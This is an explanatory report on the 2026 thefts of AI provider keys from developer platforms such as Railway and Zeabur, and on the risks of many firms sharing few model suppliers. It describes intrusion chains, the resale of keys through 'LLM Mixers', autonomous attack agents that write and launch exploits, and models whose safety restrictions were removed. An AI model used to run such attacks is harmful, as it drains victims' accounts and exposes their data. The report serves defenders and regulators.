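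Railway, which hosts applications for developers, had encrypted its customers' environment variables. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* describes how an intruder got around the encryption on 20 October. The intruder used a previously unknown flaw to read files on a machine that builds customers' programs, and found a credential there. Railway had meant the credential only for routine build tasks, but an internal system accepted it for other tasks too, which let the intruder copy Railway's source code. The code revealed a configuration mistake, which the intruder used to reach a machine that could decrypt the variables.

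The value of a platform to a thief is roughly

profit = N × p × v − c

where N is the number of customers, p is the share with a key worth stealing, v is what a key earns before its owner cancels it, and c is the cost of the break-in. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a platform has 10,000 customers, 2% of them have a useful key, and each key earns $500. The thief takes in $100,000. Breaking into one of those customers at random would bring in $10 on average, so an attack that costs $5,000 makes sense only against the platform.

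According to database logs, the intruder at Railway searched for variables whose names matched those used for AI providers' keys, and favored customers who had stored many variables.

### How stolen access becomes money

Researchers at the security company Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024) covers the case they described, in which intruders stole Amazon cloud credentials and tried to use them to run Anthropic's Claude models. The intruders had a program that checked which services a key worked with and how much use it allowed, without sending a model a real question. The program could also connect to a reverse proxy, a server that passes on buyers' requests without showing them the key. Sysdig calculated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

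The trade has since split between groups that break into companies and groups that run what Google's threat researchers call "LLM Mixers", which pool stolen keys and sell access to models. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* explains that these resellers measure each buyer's use and hide where the requests come from. A mixer does much the same technical work as a legitimate gateway. Some sellers also promise to replace an account for free if the provider blocks it, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting.

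Prices vary widely. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that in January 2026 a marketplace called silver.inc was selling access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the normal price. Its operators looked for AI servers that companies had left open to the internet, so they didn't always need a stolen key. By September, the largest discounts Google's researchers found had reached 97%. At that discount, a seller with no usage bill to pay earns $3,000 from use that costs the victim $100,000. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens in November.

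A low price alone doesn't prove that a seller uses stolen keys. The reseller Jet Night charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, when a comparable subscription normally costs $100 to $250. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* reports that Google's researchers thought Jet Night could make a profit only with stolen keys. But Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes another source of cheap access. Resellers use automated programs to register fake companies, collect the free credits that AI providers offer to start-ups, and send their buyers' requests through those accounts. Google also traced stolen keys to Jet Night, which is stronger evidence than its price. One supplier of such keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

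Some thieves want to use the models themselves. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Google's view that the cost of the best models is one of the main obstacles for criminals who want to use AI. Others may only want to hurt the victim. The security company CrowdStrike calls attacks that deliberately run up a company's bill "cost harvesting" (Shivam, *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*).

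Distillation may add to the demand for stolen keys, because it requires many answers from the model being copied. OpenCode and CommandCode, two of the platforms on Wiz's list, blamed their break-ins on distillation attempts. Railway suspects that somebody resold its customers' keys for the same purpose, but it hasn't established whether the intruder ran the resale services involved. Heavy use of a stolen key doesn't prove distillation, since a reseller with many ordinary buyers would also send many requests. Wiz mentions accusations of distillation against Chinese laboratories but, as Infobae points out, does not establish that any of them was behind these thefts.

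### The bills

On 2 November, Google and its incident-response company Mandiant reported seeing fraudulent charges from LLMjacking of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. The victims included banks, shops, technology firms and transport companies. Companies tend to call in Mandiant when an incident is serious, so these cases probably overstate the usual loss.

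A company can receive such a bill even if it doesn't use AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had the cloud provider's AI services switched off, and the attackers switched them on. CrowdStrike saw a similar case in May 2026. The cloud service at first denied an attacker access to its models, so the attacker obtained wider permissions and completed the sign-up steps. The attacker then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, before the service's limits slowed them down.

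Who pays when leaked keys are misused depends on the provider. Railway estimated the misuse of its customers' keys at $740,000. By the time it published its report in November, Amazon and Google had begun to give refunds, OpenAI was reviewing claims one by one, and Anthropic was still discussing them. OpenRouter kept to the no-refund rule in its terms. Railway promised to cover whatever the providers did not, so its customers should lose less than $740,000. Customers of a smaller platform may not get the same offer if their keys leak.

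### "Black October"

Wiz gave the series its name on 30 October. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, listed nine platforms and the causes that some had given:

| Platform | Date in October | Cause given so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 | Misused credentials |
| Andromeda | 9 | "Industry-wide attack", without details |
| Zeabur | 14 | Misused credentials |
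| Lightning AI | 15 | Misused credentials |
| OpenCode | 16–17 | An old system |
| Railway | 20 | Flaw in the system that builds programs |
| Warp | 23 | An outside supplier |
| CommandCode | 28 | Attempted distillation, which is a motive rather than a cause |
| Northflank | 30 | Still under investigation |

In all the public accounts, the intruders looked for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models. But Wiz found no single flaw or shared supplier linking the break-ins, and too little evidence to attribute them all to one group. Several groups could have chosen the same kind of target because they could sell what they found there.

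In *Agentic Attacks* (2026), McCarthy and Ramati added the twenty further incidents and described "explosive growth" in successful attacks over the previous three weeks. But they counted disclosures, and some of the attacks were older. Nvidia's Brev service appeared on Wiz's list on 2 November, but the intrusion lasted from 4 to 20 October. Chainstack appeared a day later for an intrusion at the end of October. Publicity about the first nine incidents may also have led other companies to check their systems or admit to intrusions they had already found.

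Wiz decides which incidents count as "related", but it also sells software that detects such attacks, and its reports direct customers to its products. Google owns both Wiz and Mandiant, and both work with Google's threat researchers, so agreement among them isn't independent confirmation. The platforms' own reports are better evidence that the break-ins happened, because a hosting company has little to gain from announcing that it lost its customers' passwords.

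### Two keys from theft to resale

Wiz was also able to follow two companies' keys after a break-in at one of the platforms. Both were keys to Amazon's Bedrock service:

| | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| First test of the key | Within 30 minutes of the theft | Within 30 minutes of the theft |
| Heavy use began | After 4 days | After 7 days |
| Calls | About 800,000 in 30 hours | About 1.7 million in 13 hours |
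| Successful calls | About 90% | More than 1 million |

The first test was a single request from a home internet address, made by somebody who was trying keys from several organisations within one minute. The request failed with Claude Fable 5.1 and then succeeded with Claude Opus 5.5. Over the following days, each of the two keys received between 14 and 120 calls a day, with the calls on the two keys about a minute apart. Read and McCarthy conclude that one program was checking whether both keys still worked.

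On the fourth day, somebody used the first company's key to try models from many makers and then looked up the account's limits. The bulk traffic began 22 seconds later. The key worked at Amazon data centres in several regions, and the attacker spread the calls across them, so Amazon's rate limits stopped only about 6% of the calls. Three-quarters of the successful calls went to Opus models. The second company's key had tighter restrictions, and after a week it appeared in what looked like a reseller's pool.

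Both companies had a chance to replace their keys while the thieves waited. A warning from the platform within three days would have reached both in time, but one that took nine days, as Fireworks's warning to Notion did, would have been too late for either. Two cases are too few to show how long thieves usually wait, and some OpenCode users may have had even less time.

Wiz estimated that calls made with the two keys together cost more than $100,000 at list prices, or roughly six cents per successful call. The calls that supplied Jet Night cost the victim almost $2 each. Differences in request length and model can easily explain such a gap, so the number of calls is a poor guide to the size of the bill.

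### Who was reached through stored keys

OpenCode Console manages its users' keys for AI providers, so one break-in could let a thief spend users' money at several providers at once. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that users complained of charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, though nobody has independently verified these complaints. On 17 October, the day after the attack, OpenCode told affected users to replace their keys.

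In August, an attacker used a customer's vulnerable chat application on Zeabur, another hosting platform, to reach the machines that customers shared. Zeabur's *August 2026 security incident* (2026) reports that the attacker then tested a batch of old API keys and found one that belonged to an administrator. Keys of this type had no expiry date and no limits on what they could do. The attacker used the key to read the settings of an internal service and get into Zeabur's own Amazon account.

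Zeabur closed that route and replaced internal credentials, but in mid-October an intruder got in again with long-lived administrator credentials that the company had stored unencrypted. Zeabur thinks the credentials may have leaked in August but hasn't confirmed this. Cybernews' *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed 321,810 accounts and 3,218,965 environment variables, including their values. That averages ten variables per account, and many are probably ordinary settings rather than secrets. Zeabur also confirmed that the intruder had logged in with full control to 101 servers belonging to 92 customers, but it described another 865 databases only as potentially exposed.

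Zeabur, whose website listed seven employees, announced on 19 October that it would close by the end of the year. Its founder blamed the break-ins and a system that had become too complex to maintain. Customers therefore had to replace their keys and find a new host at about the same time.

The gap between possible exposure and known harm is even wider at Railway. The intruder may have decrypted the variables of about 100,000 workspaces, but TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* stresses that this is an upper limit. The estimated $740,000 of misuse would average $7.40 per workspace, but a few customers with valuable AI keys probably bore most of it, and many lost nothing. The breach also put other secrets at risk. Social-media posts describe the theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency with keys stored at Railway, but this too is unverified.

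As a precaution, Northflank asked customers to assume that an intruder had all their environment variables and to replace every credential, although its investigation was still open. Customers who follow such advice are safer, but a news report that counted them all as victims would exaggerate the known damage.

### Other routes from a supplier to its customers

A company can lose its keys without storing them on anyone else's platform. LiteLLM is gateway software that companies can run on their own servers and supply with keys to several providers. In March 2026, attackers tampered with it, putting at risk companies that installed the altered software, which would have run inside their own networks. Such an attack can reach any company that installs the software's updates.

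An attacker can also exploit a flaw in one company's copy of LiteLLM, which exposes only the keys that company has stored there. In one of Mandiant's cases, an attacker used such a flaw to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes sustained attacks on decoy servers that imitated LiteLLM and other AI software. These attacks show that attackers are looking for such programs, but not how often attacks on real servers succeed.

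Some AI tools hold permissions instead of keys. When an employee connects a tool to a work account, the account's provider gives the tool an access token, which lets it read files or email without the employee's password. Anyone who steals the token can do the same. Such permissions linked the AI tool maker Context.ai to a break-in at the hosting platform Vercel. Vercel (2026) confirmed in April that someone had gained access to some of its internal systems.

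Trend Micro (2026) traced the attack to February, when password-stealing malware infected a computer. The intruder could read environment variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, but only in the teams the intruder had gained access to. Trend Micro, which sells security software, had at first dated the start to June 2024 and implied that customers across the whole platform had lost their secrets. On 21 April it cut its estimate of the period of access from 22 months to about two and apologised for overstating the reach.

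A customer may also give a supplier standing access to its cloud account. Qubole, a data-processing platform, works on data inside its customers' Amazon accounts. Each customer creates a role, a set of permissions that Qubole's account can take on when needed. When Qubole asks to use the role, the customer's account checks that the request comes from Qubole and includes an agreed identifier. Customers therefore don't have to give Qubole a permanent password.

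This arrangement failed when somebody obtained credentials for Qubole's account. Morrow, Johnstone and Read (2026) describe in *Trusted by Default* how the attacker entered several customers' accounts between 14 and 26 October. Every request they attributed to the attacker included an identifier and succeeded. The attacker downloaded stored files, sometimes whole folders at a time, and tested any passwords and keys that turned up.

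Most of the roles were otherwise idle. In most of the accounts that Morrow and colleagues examined, the attacker made the only requests from Qubole's account that month, so those customers were exposed through a connection they no longer seemed to use. They had no Qubole key to replace, so they had to remove or change the role itself. This theft was confirmed, unlike the possible exposures at Railway and Northflank, because the investigators saw the attacker download the files.

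### What automated attack tools changed

Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of a "swarm" of AI agents. Railway described its 26-hour struggle with the intruder as a contest between agents, and believes the attacker used models with their safety restrictions removed. It did not publish the evidence for this.

The best-known tool is ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡* explains that ARTEX has six specialised agents, which use an outside language model to turn the operator's goal into commands. If a command fails, the agents read the error and try something else. In one campaign, the attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first stolen account to deep access, but once took only 15 minutes. ARTEX mostly combines familiar weaknesses,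 such as stolen passwords and wrong settings, faster than a person could.

This lowers c, the cost of each break-in, and makes it practical for a thief to try many platforms at once. McCarthy and Ramati followed one campaign that they tied, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. Automation also helps thieves sort what they steal. Google found a server with a control panel for organising and checking more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys to AI services.

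The tools still make mistakes. They leave a lot of evidence, and some label their activity "pentest" in the victim's records. Security software has blocked some of their attempts, and others failed because the stolen account had too few permissions. AI-written attack code is also often useless. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed attack programs that didn't work appeared online.

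In September, Google's researchers had not yet seen criminals run a fully automatic attack. By November they had found a system that compared software before and after a fix, identified the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it without human involvement. The evidence came from one server that its operator had left exposed, and the apparent targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. This evidence doesn't show that the October attacks on AI platforms ran without human direction.

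Attacks that use ARTEX are not necessarily the work of the same attacker, because the tool has hundreds of modified versions and unrelated groups use it. The FBI issued a warning about ARTEX on 13 November. Earlier that month, it had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, some of which may belong to legitimate testers. The FBI also linked ARTEX to the theft of about 67,000 people's data from a South Korean financial company, and to a break-in at a backup service through which the attackers could have entered more than 2,250 customers' systems.

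## What fails together when many firms share one model or provider?

Suppose that each of 100 firms has a 1% chance of losing its AI service in a given year (an invented figure). On average, one firm a year loses it, whether the firms run 100 separate systems or all rent from one provider. The bad years are very different:

| Firms that fail in a year | 100 separate systems | One shared provider |
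|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 99% |
| 1 to 9 | 63.4% | 0% |
| 10 or more | About 8 in 100 million | 1% (all 100 fail) |

The figure for ten or more failures among separate systems comes from adding up the chances of exactly 10, 11, 12 and so on:

P(10 or more) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 100

C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k firms fail. Engineers call the failure of several systems from one shared cause a common-cause failure. A firm that looks only at its own risk has no reason to worry about common-cause failure, because its chance of failing is 1% in both columns. The difference matters to anyone who depends on many of the firms at once, such as a financial regulator.

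Most firms share only part of their risk. If a fifth of each firm's 1% chance of failure comes from a common provider and the rest from its own systems, the chance that ten or more fail together is about 0.2%. That is still about 26,000 times the chance if their systems were fully separate.

Adding providers makes group failures smaller but more frequent. If 100 firms divide equally among four independent providers, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, there is nearly a 4% chance that at least 25 firms fail that year, but only a one in 100 million chance that all of them do.

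### How concentrated are the suppliers?

Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding up the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

H is 1 for a monopoly and 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 for four equal suppliers. It is also the chance that two randomly chosen dollars spent in the market went to the same supplier. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if H is above 0.18.

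H also enters directly into the risk of shared failure. If each supplier fails independently with chance p and takes all its customers down with it, the share of the market that fails in a year has a variance (a measure of how widely it swings around its average) of

p × (1 − p) × H

The average loss doesn't depend on H at all, but the swings do.

For model services, the most recent market shares come from Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), which gives Anthropic 55% of companies' spending on model interfaces, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The sum of the squared shares is 0.55² + 0.31² + 0.09² = 0.41, and the remaining 5% of the market adds almost nothing. The previous year's shares (40%, 27% and 21%) give about 0.28, so the market became much more concentrated in twelve months.

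| What firms depend on | Largest suppliers | H | Equal suppliers that would give the same H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model services, September 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 0.14 | 7 |
| Ownership of AI chips, end of 2025 | Five companies with 71% together | At least 0.10 | At most 10 |
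| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, with more than half | Above 0.25 | Fewer than 4 |

The cloud shares are estimates by Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) gives most of them, and ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) adds shares for several smaller companies. A year earlier, Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) put the three leaders at 29%, 20% and 13%. Hosting has therefore become slightly less concentrated, while model services have become more concentrated.

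The chip figures come from *hyperscalers control most compute*, in which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The table gives a lower limit for H because the sum of the squared shares is smallest when the five companies have equal shares. Epoch AI also finds that Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. Dependence on Nvidia differs from dependence on a host because chips that a host already owns would keep working if Nvidia stopped selling them. But a flaw in Nvidia's software, such as the one in its Container Toolkit, can affect many hosts at once.

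Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which its report ranks first. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) explains that the report's market shares are estimates that draw on a September survey of almost 400 American decision-makers. An earlier survey by the investment firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, ranked OpenAI first with about 56% of spending on models. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that the 100 executives surveyed expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each. Those shares give an H of about 0.35. Each investor ranks a company it partly owns first, but both sets of figures describe a market about as concentrated as one with two or three equal suppliers.

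Other measures put different providers first. In payment data from the billing company Ramp, 34.4% of firms paid Anthropic in April 2026 and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). These percentages can't be used in the formula because one firm may pay both. On 30 November, customers of the gateway OpenRouter spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

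Spending also understates the use of cheap models. Open models received 4% of American companies' spending on models but processed 19% of their tokens. According to 岳, Moonshot's Kimi models took 61% of that 4%, DeepSeek's 15% and Zhipu's GLM 11%, which again gives an H of about 0.41. The risk is different here, though, because many hosts can run Kimi. A break-in at one host leaves the others working, but a flaw in Kimi's weights would exist at all of them.

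The table probably overstates how diverse hosting is, because it counts companies as separate even when one runs on another's machines. Synergy lists OpenAI and Anthropic as cloud suppliers because of the platforms they sell, but OpenAI rents from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which are all in the same ranking.

### The monoculture argument

Farmers who plant a single variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) applied this idea to computers in *CyberInsecurity*, a paper for a trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft's dominance. They noted that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. A worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) could exploit the same flaws on nearly every computer it reached. Nimda and Slammer had recently spread in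 this way.

Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare machine of the same kind protects against random faults, such as a broken disk, but only a different kind of machine helps when an attack works on both the original and the spare. A firm that rents the same open-weight model from two hosts has redundancy and can keep working if one host goes down, but an input that makes the model misbehave will probably work at both hosts.

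Their argument applies less well to break-ins at a provider. They were worried about millions of home computers whose owners knew little about security. They thought society could protect a unique, valuable target by concentrating money and skilled people around it, and a large model provider is more like that kind of target than like a home computer.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm doesn't fail. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own ranking, which is independent of its rival's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

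A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm. A ranking is either correct or exactly upside down. Each firm's own ranking is correct 70% of the time, and the algorithm is correct 80% of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 5.13 | 4.82 |
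| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.82 | 5.00 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then gets 5.00, less than the 5.13 it would get if both kept their own rankings. They do worse because neither firm hires the best candidate when the shared algorithm is upside down, which happens 20% of the time. Two independent rankings are both upside down only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time.

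Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under two general conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though it leaves them worse off in total. Not every more accurate algorithm causes this loss. In the example, one that was right 90% of the time would leave both firms better off.

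Later theory suggests that the loss is usually small. In the example it is only 2.5%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared system can do better than separate ones if it combines several independent algorithms. In its simulations, the combined system made the best hires, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single shared algorithm did noticeably worse.

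These replies concern the quality of decisions. A combined system that every firm rents from one company can still go offline or leak everyone's data at once.

### When everyone rejects the same person

An average can also hide who bears the errors. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied people who get a bad result from every system they deal with, such as an applicant whom every employer's software rejects. Their measure compares how often this happens with how often it would happen if the systems failed independently:

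homogenisation = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

Suppose three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If their errors were independent, all three would wrongly reject 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of applicants. If all three actually wrongly reject 2%, that is 20 times the rate expected from independent errors. Each lender could be 90% accurate in either case.

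Bommasani and colleagues tested whether models that share components are more likely to fail the same people. They trained small models to predict things such as income and health insurance from credit and census records. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, so checking each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

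Sharing a base model had mixed effects. In a test on photographs of celebrities, models built on the shared base model CLIP made fewer errors in common than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that the models trained from scratch had all picked up the quirks of the same small photo collection. But among the models built on CLIP, those with only the last layer retrained failed the same people more often than those that were fully retrained, and a test on text gave a similar result. Similarly, Wang and colleagues had found that attacks on customised image models worked best where the company had retrained least.

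### Different brands, similar mistakes

A firm might try to avoid these problems by buying from two model makers and checking one model's answers against the other's. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often they do, using three sets of answers:

| Task | Models | Items per model | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
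|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions, Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| General-knowledge questions, Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Rating how well a résumé fits a job | 20 | 1,800 | Not applicable, since the answers were scores | Not applicable |

The researchers counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. Every pair of models on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and 97.5% of pairs on Helm, agreed on these questions more often than random guessing would explain. For the résumés, the researchers compared the models' scores with human ratings and found that the models tended to err in the same direction.

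Checking one model's answers against another's catches fewer errors when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of four-choice questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions and would choose the same wrong answer on a third of those, so the check would miss an error on 0.33% of questions. Now suppose both models tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are wrong on 6% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those. The check then misses an error on 3.6% of questions, about eleven times as many.

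Models from different companies still often make the same mistakes. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and coming from the same company raised this by only 2.2 percentage points. The maker mattered more on Hugging Face's leaderboard, where a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture added 7.6. Accuracy had a much larger effect than the maker on Helm, where agreement rose by 13.5 points if both models were one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between models) more accurate than average. A firm that picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get two models with unusually similar errors.

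Different brand names can also hide a close relationship between models. A Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

Models can make the same errors without sharing any components, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. People who took the same test would also agree on some wrong answers. Random guessing is therefore a low baseline for judging how often models agree, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. This limitation weakens the claim that models are copies of one another, but shared errors are still a problem for a firm that needs its second model to catch the first one's mistakes.

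They also simulated job markets in which every employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would get no interview anywhere. If all 20 used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. With 20 different models, about 20% got none, which is far fewer than with a shared model but still far more than with random rankings. Some of the people who got none may have been unsuitable for the job.

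Applicants as a group didn't always lose from a shared model. When each employer could hire only one person and kept making offers until it filled the post, applicants the model favoured received several offers and could take the job they liked best. Employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model and best when each used a recent model from a different maker, even though these recent models made more similar errors than randomly chosen models did.

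The models in that study are now old, but a newer test gives a similar result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The weaker models probably explain part of that gap, since they can outvote a better one even when their errors differ.

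All these tests used multiple-choice questions or numerical scores. Two models writing a contract or a program can differ in many more ways, and nobody has measured at this scale how often they make the same mistake in such tasks.

### Losing the service without a break-in

An ordinary technical fault can cut customers off from a service. On 10 June 2025, a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's graphics processors from its network, disrupting ChatGPT and the company's API for hours. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the automatic system that maintains internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases erased the database's address in Amazon's Virginia region. Other Amazon services depended on that database, so the disruption lasted more than 14 hours and affected companies as different as Snapchat, Signal and the AI search company Perplexity.

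On 18 November 2025, a Cloudflare outage left many people unable to reach either ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude for about three hours. Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for a large share of the web, had sent its machines a settings file that had grown too large for its software to load. Keeping an account with one service as a backup for its rival would not have helped these users. That June, a Google Cloud failure had taken down one of Cloudflare's own storage services, exposing a hidden dependency.

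A backup host can protect a firm much less if it shares a hidden dependency with the main host. As a hypothetical example, suppose a firm uses two hosts that are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or 53 minutes a year. But if half of each host's downtime comes from outages at a cloud company they both rely on, both are down about 0.5% of the time, or 44 hours a year.

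Smaller faults at a provider can also affect its customers' products. GitLab's *2025-11-01* (2025) records a slowdown in models that GitLab, a platform for software developers, ran at Fireworks AI. GitLab's score for response speed in one European region fell to 85.59%, below its target. GitLab gave the incident its lowest severity rating and recorded the cause as "Upstream incident". The slowdown happened almost a year before the break-ins at Fireworks and was unrelated to them. GitLab's customers noticed slower answers, but they can't tell from the public record which company further up the chain had the problem.

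Customers still worried about reliability in 2026. The Decoder reported that Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, listed users' complaints about Claude's outages and declining quality among the threats to Anthropic's growth.

An outage usually ends within hours, but a provider's decision to withdraw access may be permanent. After SpaceX, which sells competing AI models, bought Cursor, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to OpenAI's models. It proposed 12 November as the final day, which gave Cursor 76 days' notice. A company whose product depended on OpenAI alone would have had to choose another model, rewrite its prompts and test the result in that time.

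Customers can also lose one model while the rest of a provider's service continues, as in the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026. A product built closely around one model faces this risk even if its provider never has an outage.

Many large companies already have more than one supplier. In a16z's survey, 81% used models from at least three families. But a firm that uses one model for programming and another for customer service depends on both, and has no backup for either unless it has tested each model on the other task.

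### Are large providers safer?

Defenders of concentration reply that a large provider can afford better security than its customers can. It can employ specialists around the clock and fix a flaw once for every customer. If the provider is safer, moving to it lowers the average loss even though it creates a shared risk.

Suppose 100 firms would each have a 5% yearly chance of a breach if they ran their own systems, while a shared provider has a 1% chance of a breach that hits all of them (all invented figures). On average, five firms a year would be breached with separate systems and one with the shared provider. But the chance that 20 or more firms are breached in the same year is about one in ten million with separate systems and one in 100 with the provider. Each firm is right to move because doing so lowers its own risk. Society also gains on average unless 100 breaches at once do more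 than 500 times the harm of a single breach, since a 1% chance of 500 times the harm equals five single breaches a year. The harm could grow that much if, for example, there were too few investigators to help every firm.

The provider's 1% may not stay at 1%, either, because a platform becomes a more attractive target as it gains customers.

The breaches of 2026 partly support the defenders. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, were not among the nine platforms on Wiz's October list. Fireworks AI and Zeabur, which were on it, are far smaller. But Nvidia's Brev service soon joined the list, and Nvidia has more money for security than almost any company in the world. Brev is a small part of Nvidia, which suggests that a parent company's resources don't automatically protect every service it owns.

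This record is weak evidence. Wiz, which Google owns, was looking for attacks on platforms for AI developers, and most of those platforms are young companies. Nobody has counted how many small platforms escaped. More importantly, the claim is that providers are safer than customers who run their own systems, and a list of breached providers can't show that. Companies that run their own software were also breached, some through flaws in their own copies of the LiteLLM gateway.

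A large provider's defences also protect only its own systems. They didn't prevent the theft of Bedrock customers' keys from a smaller platform, or of OpenAI customers' details from Mixpanel. A firm that reaches a well-defended provider through a small gateway still depends on the gateway's security.

### What financial authorities have done

Financial regulators have gone further than most in treating shared suppliers as an industry-wide risk. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the world's major economies but can only make recommendations, warned in November 2024 that dependence on a few AI suppliers could make the financial system more fragile. It also warned about cyberattacks, poor data or model oversight, and similar models that lead firms to trade alike. In October 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring these risks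 and lacked good data.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities name the technology suppliers that are critical to finance. They consider how much harm a supplier's failure would do, how many important financial firms rely on it and how easily those firms could replace it. A supervisor can then demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate faces daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. A supplier doesn't have to follow the recommendations, but national authorities can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using its services.

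The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM and SAP, along with telecoms, data and consulting companies. Several of these companies develop AI models, but they are covered as suppliers of cloud and other technology services. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the list, possibly because a bank can rent their models through Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which makes the cloud company its direct supplier. The authorities revise the list every year, and growing use of AI for important banking work could change which companies are on it.

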